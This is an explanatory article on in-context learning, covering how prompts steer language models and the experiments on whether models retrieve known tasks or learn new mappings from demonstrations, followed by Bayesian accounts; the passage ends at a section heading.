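# Steering language models through in-context learning, and why its mechanism matters for alignment

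## What does it mean to steer a language model through its prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task, or to do it better, because of what its prompt contains, with no change to the model itself. For example, a user can paste in a few translated sentences and the model will translate the next one, or a company can put instructions before every conversation so that its chatbot answers in a certain tone. Both are steering, which means deliberately changing what a model does. Developers can also steer a model by training it further or by altering its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs), but anyone who can use the model can write a prompt. Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the model when a prompt works.

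### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a sentence, an essay or a computer program.

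How the model turns text into probabilities depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Developers set the parameters by pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position they score its error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. They then adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

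Developers train most models that people talk to further, first on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Any further training that changes the parameters is called fine-tuning. Once training ends, the parameters stay frozen, as Millière (2023) stresses in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, so nothing a user types changes them.

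A prompt is the text a person gives the model to continue. It may contain an instruction, which describes the task in words, or demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their outputs. Developers usually add a system prompt, which comes before the user's text and sets the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin cite one that Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 4. It is 1,700 words long and covers topics as different as the length of bullet points and refusing to help with chemical weapons. The model receives the system prompt and the user's text as one string.

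That string has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's overview of a model it released in September, reports a window of one million.

### Where the name comes from

Before GPT-3, people usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the task in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. They described learning as two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which slowly gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", happens while the model processes a single prompt and adapts to the task it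 finds there. They called a prompt "zero-shot" if it had an instruction but no demonstrations, "one-shot" if it had one demonstration, and "few-shot" if it had as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so an ordinary language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. When the researchers recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose to 86%, from 76% with no demonstrations. With a single demonstration it was only 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern. The demonstrations can hardly have taught GPT-3 any vocabulary, but they showed it the form of answer the researchers wanted.

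It was an open question from the start whether "learning" is the right word for this. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues said they meant their terms to be neutral between a model that learns a new task from scratch and one that recognises a pattern from its training.

The meaning of "in-context learning" has also shifted slightly. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes demonstrations in its definition and treats the instruction as optional. Jurafsky and Martin use the term for any improvement that comes from the prompt without a parameter update. The wider sense is more useful for steering, since system prompts consist largely of instructions.

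### Steering toward what?

The target of steering is the intended task, meaning the task or manner of behaving that the developer or user wants from the model. Alignment is a related but different idea. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is "trying" (the paper's quotation marks) to behave as some human intends, and takes that human to be the model's developer.

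Under this definition, an aligned model can still make mistakes, because it may lack the ability to do what its developer wants. It can also be dangerous if its developer wants something dangerous. A prompt that produces the right output once is only partial evidence of alignment, because the definition concerns what the model is aiming at, which its output shows only indirectly. Users write prompts too, and can use them to steer a model away from what its developer intended.

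### One prompt, two ways to answer it

Suppose a prompt contains three short film reviews, each with a label, and then a fourth review without one. The model supplies the missing label the same way it generates any other text, by predicting the most probable next token. If it gives "negative" a higher probability than "positive", its answer is "negative".

The table shows the same four reviews under three sets of labels. The last two rows show the answers that two different processes would produce.

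| Review | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, clever script and a perfect cast." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | positive | foo |
| "I laughed from start to finish." | positive | negative | bar |
| "The plot falls apart after ten minutes." | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer by retrieval* | negative | negative | no basis for a choice |
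| *Answer by task learning* | negative | positive | foo |

Retrieval means using the prompt as a cue to select a task, or knowledge, that the model acquired in pretraining. The web is full of film reviews with verdicts attached. A model that meets some reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" can recognise sentiment classification and then judge the fourth review as it would have judged it anyway. It need not look at which label goes with which review. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, who call this "task recognition", turn that last point into a definition:

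$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here *x* is the new review and *y* is its label, and the *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the reviews and labels in the demonstrations. On the left the model has the review-label pairs, while on the right it has the same reviews and labels without the pairing between them. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the three reviews would not change the model's prediction.

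Task learning means using the way the demonstrations pair inputs with labels to infer a mapping that the model did not already have. With the swapped labels, a model that does this will infer that good reviews get "negative" and call the bad fourth review "positive". With the invented labels, the model has to learn the mapping from the demonstrations, because "foo" and "bar" carry no hint about films. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) used all three kinds of labels, including "foo" and "bar", to distinguish the two processes. Researchers have since found both in real models, in proportions that vary with the model's size and training.

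People nearly always use ordinary labels, and with these the two processes give the same answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which process the model used.

The contrast can also be overstated. Three demonstrations are consistent with many rules. The reviews in the table fit "use the second label whenever the review mentions a length of time" as well as they fit a rule about praise and blame. A model that settles on praise and blame is relying on what it learned about reviews in pretraining, and in the invented-label case it may learn only which nonsense word stands for which verdict. Pan and colleagues concede something similar, writing that if a model solves the abstract version by matching the demonstrations to concepts it already has, one could regard that as an advanced form of task recognition.

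Neither process is always better for steering. Someone who swaps the labels by accident wants the model to ignore the mistake, and retrieval does that. But a complaints department might use "positive" the way a medical laboratory does, to mean that it found what it was looking for. For that department a bad review is positive, and a model that falls back on the usual meaning will get every case wrong.

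### Why people steer by prompt

The simplest reason to steer a model through its prompt is that a prompt needs no training. Fine-tuning takes labelled data, powerful hardware and hours or days, whereas a new prompt takes effect the next time the model runs. Anthropic recommends trying prompts before fine-tuning for these reasons in its developer guide, and adds that prompts usually carry over when the company updates a model, while a fine-tuned version may need training again. Anthropic sells access to its models by the token, so it is hardly neutral, but Brown and colleagues had already described the burden of collecting a new dataset for every task.

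Prompting also doesn't require access to a model's weights (another name for its parameters). Most of the strongest models run on their owners' computers, and customers use them over the internet. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a person can use in-context learning on such a model from a smartphone.

People can also read a prompt. For example, OpenAI published the code for its coding tool Codex, including what looks like the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* highlighted a passage that bars the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that, from GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models increasingly put such creatures into their metaphors, and that the change was too gradual for any single test to reveal.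 The ban's purpose is clear from its text, but people cannot identify the habit by reading the parameters in the same way. The ban does not remove the habit, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Finally, a developer can undo a prompt at once. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make the models less wordy. Part of it read "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". According to Anthropic, the line, in combination with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the models' coding, and the company removed it on April 20. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports a 3 percent drop on a broader set of tests that the company ran later. Anthropic had not foreseen that an instruction about length would affect the quality of code.

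### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up from it is gone at the next run unless someone supplies the text again. This isn't obvious to chatbot users because chatbots send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. The "memory" features of some chatbots work the same way. Aalto University's *In-context Learning*, a page of an online course, explains that the application stores some text outside the model's parameters and includes it in later conversations.

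So a developer who steers by prompt pays for the prompt on every run. At Claude Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, a system prompt of 1,700 words would cost about two cents per run. That is small for one question but adds up for a product that answers millions. The prompt also takes up room in the context window that the user's own material could fill, though this matters much less in a window of a million tokens than it did in one of 2,048.

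Prompting is also brittle, as van Duijn and colleagues put it, because a change in the wording or the choice of examples can change the result. Output can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In a harmless example from the Aalto course, a model asked to translate three Finnish words put arrows between the words on one run and dashes on another. A single demonstration is enough to set a format like that. It is much less clear what would be enough, or how well prompts steer, when the intended task conflicts with something the model learned over the whole of its training. Another question is whether researchers could steer a model better if they could tell whether it was retrieving a task it knew or learning one from the prompt.

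## Does the model retrieve a known task or learn a new one?

Language models both retrieve known tasks and learn new ones, and how much they do of each depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Correct answers under ordinary labels are consistent with either process, so researchers altered the demonstrations to see how this affected the answers. They altered them in different ways, and their early results seemed to contradict one another.

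### Random labels that did little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started the argument with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and paraphrase. They gave each model 16 demonstrations, either all with their correct labels or with each label drawn at random from those the task allows, so a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". For comparison, they also ran the models with no demonstrations.

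Random labels in the demonstrations lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A model that learned from the pairing of inputs with labels should have done badly. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels were better than none. With GPT-J (6 billion parameters), wrong-label demonstrations kept 97% of the improvement that correct ones gave on multiple-choice questions, but performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

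Min and colleagues then altered other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the real inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The researchers concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them. On this view, the model already has the mapping from text to label, so in-context learning is almost entirely retrieval.

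Min and colleagues' evidence was narrower than it looked. Their 12 models were six language models, each run in two ways (predicting the label from the input, or the input from the label). Only GPT-3 had more than 13 billion parameters, and they ran it on just six of the datasets for lack of resources. They also acknowledged in a footnote that several of the smaller models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so bad labels could not have lowered those models' accuracy much there.

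### Larger models learn the mapping

Pan and colleagues tested how the result changed with model size. They ran GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters) and Meta's OPT and LLaMA (up to about 65 billion) on 16 classification datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations. They measured retrieval by using random labels, and task learning by replacing the labels with digits, letters or symbols meant to give no hint of the task. The models still associated "0" with "negative", so the researchers drew a new assignment of digits to labels for every prompt.

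With random labels, accuracy hardly changed from one model to the next. The smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with only eight demonstrations, and more demonstrations added little. With digits as labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones improved steeply with more. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the experiment did as well with digits as with the correct words. The largest LLaMA model also improved but still did worse with digits. Accuracy with digits rose less with model size on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment classification.

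A small model can retrieve a familiar task from a handful of demonstrations, but learning a new mapping takes a larger model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Haolin Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) reports that the two abilities also depend on different attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Random labels isolate retrieval only in a model that ignores how inputs are paired with labels. A model that uses the pairing will also pick up the noise in it, so the flat line may understate how well the largest models retrieve.

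### Labels that contradict what the model knows

With digits, a model has no prior knowledge to use. Swapped labels are a harder test because they conflict with something the model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues swapped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the swap keeps its usual accuracy and a model that follows it falls below 50%.

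The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its usual answers, so it followed the prompt most of the time. The accuracy of small models barely changed. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing. The demonstrations made them abandon the usual meaning of the labels, but they did not adopt the new one.

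Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM, a base model, with Flan-PaLM, the same model after fine-tuning on instructions. With swapped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance, which means that fine-tuning had made it rely more on what the labels normally mean. But Flan-PaLM was better at learning invented labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. These results matter for steering because most of the models people use have had some instruction training. The stronger reliance on normal meanings may not be general, though, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed the swapped labels well.

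Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, doubted that even large models fully override what they learned in pretraining. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's top answer and the probability it gave each label, for every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as would fit in the context window. With swapped labels, the models followed the demonstrations far more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off with more demonstrations. An instruction explaining that the labels were swapped helped at first but made no difference after enough demonstrations.

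The two results are compatible because Wei and colleagues measured accuracy, which is the same whether a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% or 99% for a bad review. The difference in certainty could matter for steering, because later text can more easily reverse a weak preference for the intended answer. Kossen and colleagues also gave models equal numbers of ordinary and swapped demonstrations in different orders, and the answers leaned toward whichever kind came last.

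They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and asked models to identify the author of each one. Pretraining might have taught a model what authorship identification is, but not how these two people write. Every model except one small version of Falcon did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Some of the improvement over guessing must therefore come from task learning.

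### Why the early results disagreed

Kossen and colleagues gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little harm from random labels. Accuracy hides changes in the model's confidence. The harm grows with the number of demonstrations, and the 2022 experiments used only 16. Larger models react more strongly to random labels, and only one of the models in those experiments had more than 20 billion parameters. Some of the models may also have been close to guessing on some tasks even with correct labels.

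The label designs also tested different abilities. Random labels test whether a model needs the correct pairing of inputs and labels, invented labels whether it can learn a new pairing, and swapped labels whether it replaces one it already has. The largest GPT-3 model lost little accuracy with random labels, matched its normal accuracy with digits as labels, and fell to chance, but not below it, with swapped labels. Any one of these results alone would give a misleading picture of how GPT-3 uses demonstrations.

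The tasks differed as well. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to sort the conflicting results by whether the model recognises the task and whether the prompt contains a demonstration similar to the new input. To test recognition, they decoded the model's internal state at the label tokens and checked whether a word naming the task, such as "capital" for a list of countries and capitals, ranked near the top at any layer. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters.

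When a model recognised the task and the prompt had no similar demonstration, random labels made little difference, as Min and colleagues had reported. In that case a single demonstration beat an instruction, and further ones added little. When a model did not recognise the task but the prompt contained a similar demonstration, it copied that demonstration's label, right or wrong. Without recognition or a similar demonstration, in-context learning failed, and the models tended to repeat the label of the first demonstration. In the main test of recognised tasks, the similar demonstration was an extreme case, because it was the new input itself, already labelled. Even so, the experiments show how two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions, since correct labels hardly matter on a well-known task such as film reviews but matter a great deal on a task the model does not recognise.

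### Measuring the mixture with numbers

In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) argued that retrieval and task learning are ends of a spectrum, and that a prompt can move a model along it. They used regression (predicting a number) rather than classification, where an answer is either right or wrong, which makes it hard to see the two processes at work together.

The researchers used three datasets, covering Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, the annual medical costs of people in the United States, and the 2019 prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. A typical example from the car data pairs a fuel economy of 16 and a mileage of 0 with a price of 95,595. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B on 300 new cases per dataset, with one, two or three features (such as mileage) and with 0, 10, 30 or 100 examples in the prompt. They wrote the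 prompts in four ways.

| Prompt | Names of the features | Outputs in the examples | What the model can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named features | real | real | its own knowledge and the examples |
| Anonymised features | "Feature 1", "Feature 2" | real | mainly the examples |
| Random outputs | real | random numbers | its own knowledge, against misleading examples |
| No examples | real | none, only the average and spread | its own knowledge |

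Random outputs gave the worst predictions, and the predictions got worse as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. If the models had been using the examples only to recognise the task, as Min and colleagues' account holds, random outputs should have done little damage.

The models predicted better with named features than with anonymised ones, by a wide margin with 10 examples and by almost nothing with 100. The names helped because of their meaning. When the researchers replaced "Smoker Status" with an unrelated name such as "Married", the models did no better than with anonymised features. With 10 examples and real names, the language models also generally beat ridge regression and random forests, two standard statistical methods fitted to the same examples. The admissions data was an exception. Without examples, the models' predictions there were mostly no better than always predicting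 the average, and the names did not help.

To put a number on the value of the names, Nafar and colleagues defined a Knowledge Effect Ratio:

$$\text{KER} = \frac{|\hat{y}_{\text{anon}} - y| - |\hat{y}_{\text{named}} - y|}{|\hat{y}_{\text{anon}} - y|} \times 100$$

Here *y* is the true value, and the two predictions come from the prompts with anonymised and with named features. Suppose the true value is 100. If the model predicts 140 with anonymised features and 110 with named features, the names reduce the error from 40 to 10, so the ratio is 30/40, or 75%. If it had predicted 150 with named features, the error would have risen to 50 and the ratio would have been −25%. The researchers took the median over each set of cases to limit the effect of extreme values. The ratio was highest with 10 examples and stayed near zero on the admissions data.

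The ratio measures how much the names help, not how much of a prediction comes from retrieval. A ratio near zero can mean that training gave the model no useful information about the subject, as with the admissions data, or that the examples have made such information redundant, as with 100 examples of car prices.

Nafar and colleagues concluded that more examples push a model toward learning and more named features push it toward retrieval. The evidence for the first claim is good, because random outputs did more damage as the number of examples grew. The second is more of a conjecture. With 100 examples, results became less steady as the researchers named more features, and they interpreted this as the model's knowledge sometimes overriding the examples. They therefore advise people who write prompts to name the features and use fewer examples when the model knows the subject, and to drop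 the less important features to make room for more examples when it doesn't.

They also found a flaw in their own design. Anonymising the features was meant to leave the model with only the examples. But adding more anonymised features improved the language models' predictions more than those of the statistical methods, and the improvement did not match each feature's actual importance. This did not happen on the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have seen. The researchers suspected data contamination, meaning that the models had seen these numbers in training and could recognise them without any names. If so, some of what looks like learning in the anonymised prompts is retrieval. They recommended testing models on data from outside the United States, or on distributions that common formulas do not approximate.

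### Copying an example or applying a rule

Even the newest of these models, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3, are several generations behind those in use today. The experiments still show that one model can both retrieve a known task and learn a new one, but their numbers come from models that few people would now choose.

More recent work asks what a model does with the demonstrations when it does use them. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) uses a puzzle in which copying a nearby demonstration and applying a rule lead to different answers. For example, a prompt might establish that "small" takes the ending -ka, "big" takes -lo, "one" takes -ti and "many" takes -ru. Its demonstrations then give made-up nouns in the forms for "small one", "small many" and "big one", and the model has to supply "big many" for a new noun, "blick". Applying the definitions gives *blick-lo-ru*,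 while copying from the closest demonstration, "big one", gives *blick-lo-ti*. The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining.

The researchers measured a model's preference as the probability it gave to the copied form divided by the total probability of the copied and correct forms. If a model gives the copied form 6% and the correct one 2%, the copied form's share is 75%. Of the 17 models they ran, the copied form's share was at least 70% in six, at most 30% in eight, and in between in three. The table lists five of the models.

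| Model | Copied answer's share | Correct form ranked first of four | Correct form written without choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Pan and colleagues found that task learning appears as models get larger. That holds here within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, but not within Pythia, where the 2.8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 12-billion-parameter one. It also doesn't hold across families, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 applies the rule while the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copies.

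Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' access to individual parts of the prompt to see which controlled the answer. In the Pythia models, the ending in the closest demonstration had a larger effect than the word for the requested value ("many" in the example above). In the models that applied the rule, that word had several times the effect of the ending.

The researchers dated the change from one state to the other using versions of OLMo-2 7B that its developers saved during pretraining. The requested word took control between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. The model's accuracy on the four-way choice did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Pythia's pretraining ended at about 300 billion tokens, so it may have stopped too early. But training length is not the only requirement. Of sixteen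 other training runs that the researchers followed, four ended up able to apply the rule by their criterion and eleven did not.

They then tried to teach the skill by continuing to pretrain SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on data that included 3% synthetic documents. Like the puzzle, these documents defined endings and then required the model to produce them. The copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. Ordinary text that happened to contain definitions had no such effect.

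A different kind of training, on exercises the researchers made from real documents, taught the model to use whatever labels a prompt assigns. It raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a question-classification dataset and 17.2 points on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, but it did not change accuracy on the word-ending puzzle.

Neither the copied answer nor the correct one can come from pretraining, so both depend on the demonstrations, but a model that copies has learned much less than one that applies the rule. A model can also get better at one use of the prompt without getting better at another, so how much it learns from context depends on which use is measured. The experiments cover one kind of puzzle and models of at most 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish how the largest models behave.

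### Learning functions that nobody has written down

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, February 2026) avoided the contamination problem by generating its data at random. The researchers drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. A setting called the kernel determines how smooth the curves are and how quickly they vary. The researchers took 200 functions from each of four kernels, with inputs of one to four numbers. They gave each model between 0 and 49 noisy points from a function and asked it to predict the next value. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

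One benchmark for the models' errors was Gaussian-process regression, which starts from the right family of functions and so comes close to the lowest achievable error. The other was a rule that returns the value of the nearest point so far, which gives the error a model would have if it only copied. The models' errors were close to the regression's and well below the copying rule's. On some functions that vary quickly, the models beat the regression after a few points, so its error is only an approximate lower bound. The 14-billion-parameter model was noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but going up to 32 billion made no significant difference.

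No model could have retrieved these functions, but the models did have a prior, meaning that they treated some functions as more probable before any evidence from the prompt. Akata and colleagues checked which kernel made a model's predictions most likely. They found that the prior favored rough, unpredictable functions when the input was a single number and smoother ones when it was three or four numbers. They point out that the single-number finding is shaky, because kernels for rough functions spread their predictions widely and make almost any guess look likely. After a correction for this, the models still favored functions that vary quickly. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the prior toward smoothness and lowered the models' errors on new smooth functions.

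So pretraining affects what the model infers from the points even in a task designed to contain nothing familiar. Researchers disagree about whether the model is doing Bayesian inference or running a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, inside the network.

### New material and the strongest models

The experiments on labels, word endings and functions are small and clean. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University, 2026) tested ten of the strongest models of late 2025 on tasks closer to real work. Experts wrote 500 documents with information that the models could not have learned in pretraining, or were very unlikely to have. Some are fiction, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, while others alter real facts or come from very recent or obscure sources. Each document took about 20 hours to prepare, and the 1,899 tasks based on them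 require a model to use what it has just read.

The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. The model tested without the documents solved less than 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on the context. The scoring is strict, because a task has 16.6 separate requirements on average and a model must meet all of them. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true rate per requirement is probably lower, but the scores are compatible with models that learn most of the new material and still fail at least one requirement.

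Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and many were of more than one type. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the document, and 60% to 66% involved misapplying something in it. In one task, a user of a drone-delivery system asked for a nonexistent function that would bypass the system's safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out the airspace request that the documentation requires.

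The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where they had to work out a pattern from data. They did better where the document stated the rules and they only had to apply them. CL-bench is less useful for judging whether models follow the document when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. Some of its documents contain such contradictions, but the main results group tasks by the kind of document, so they don't give a separate score for those cases.

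The strongest models have improved a great deal since then, at least at inferring rules. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new grid, so every puzzle is a new task with a handful of demonstrations. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three. Smaller models are still well behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.8%.

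These scores do not mean that the gap between retrieval and learning has closed. Developers can train models on puzzles in the same format, and Yang and colleagues' experiments show how much practice with a format can help a model on new items of the same kind. The strongest models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, whereas models in the label experiments had to answer at once. GPT-6.2 works on grid puzzles partly by proposing rules in words and checking them against the examples. This is a different process from the one Min and colleagues or Pan and colleagues measured, although the parameters stay frozen in both.

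*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test by the research group Epoch AI, depends less on a familiar format. A model plays an obscure card-based board game ten times and keeps notes between games. The notes are its main way to carry lessons forward, and it reads them back as text, so any improvement is in-context learning over a very long stretch. Epoch AI measures that improvement by comparing the model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two games in total.

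In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative for every model, so practice did not help. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives after practice in one version of the test, and other leading models reached two or three more. An outside audit in July had found that the models often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and failed to correct entries that contradicted each other.

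## Is it Bayesian inference or a learning algorithm?

The experiments on labels and functions show that demonstrations change a model's predictions, but not how this happens while the parameters stay frozen. One explanation is Bayesian inference, in which the model treats the prompt as evidence about which task it is doing and weighs that evidence against how common each task was in pretraining. Another is that the network's layers run a learning algorithm on the demonstrations, such as gradient descent, the method developers use in pretraining to reduce the error in many small steps. The first explanation describes which answer the model reaches and the second describes how it gets there, so both can be true, though people often present them as rivals. The evidence for either is much stronger in small networks trained on artificial data than in real language models.

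### Inferring the task from the prompt

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that documents tend to keep to one subject. A short online biography, for example, gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues called the hidden variable behind each document a concept, and argued that the model infers a prompt's concept in the same way. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

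On this account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, \text{prompt}) \; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here *y* is the next output and *c* is a concept. The last term is the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Demonstrations change how much each concept counts in the average without changing the model's parameters.

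Suppose a model given the film reviews assigns a prior of 0.99 to the task with ordinary sentiment labels and 0.01 to the task with swapped labels. Suppose also that 90% of reviews carry the label their task prescribes. The label "positive" on a bad review then has a probability of 0.9 under the swapped task and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each swapped demonstration multiplies the odds of the swapped task by nine.

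| Swapped demonstrations | Odds of swapped to ordinary | Probability of the swapped task | Probability of "positive" for a new bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 6,561 : 99 | 99% | 89% |

The first two demonstrations change the probabilities a lot, but the model's top answer changes only at the third. If the swapped task had a much lower prior, such as one in ten thousand, the answer would change only two demonstrations later, at the fifth.

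When labels are random, about half fit the ordinary task and half fit the swapped one. Each swapped label multiplies the odds of the swapped task by nine and each ordinary label divides them by nine, so equal numbers cancel and the odds stay at their prior value of 1 to 99. The model can still tell from the reviews that the task is about sentiment, so it labels the new review as it normally would. This is a natural explanation for why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments.

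But the evidence cancels only if the model considers just those two tasks. Suppose it also considers a third, in which the labels are coin flips. One ordinary and one swapped label together have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the ordinary task, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under coin flips. Each such pair therefore makes coin flips 2.8 times more likely relative to the ordinary task, and 16 evenly split demonstrations make them about 3,500 times more likely. Even if coin flips started out a thousand times less probable than ordinary labels, they would now be more probable. So a Bayesian model should rely on the usual meaning of the labels in a short prompt with random labels, and lose confidence in it as the prompt gets longer. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that the harm grows with the number of demonstrations.

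### How well the Bayesian account fits

A prompt is odd text because it jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that inference still converges on the right concept as demonstrations accumulate, if each one carries enough information to outweigh this oddness. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs, as well as the labels, are evidence about the concept. That may be why unrelated input sentences did more harm than random labels in Min and colleagues' tests.

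Xie and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training data came from a single concept or when the prompts used concepts that were not in the training data.

The last failure is a problem for the theory in this simple form. A model that can only choose among concepts from pretraining is only doing retrieval, but larger language models can learn invented labels and digits. The theory can explain this only if the concepts include something very general, such as "use whatever mapping the demonstrations show".

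Order is another difficulty for the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian who treats the demonstrations as independent would draw the same conclusion whatever their order. Yet reordering the same four demonstrations changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' small models by 10 to 40%, and order matters in large models too. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of statistical priors, cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's current forecast to equal the average forecast they expect to make after the next observation. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance but expects to say 40% on average after looking at the barometer should already say 40%. These results are evidence against exact Bayesian inference in language models, though the models might still approximate it.

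### One step of gradient descent inside a network

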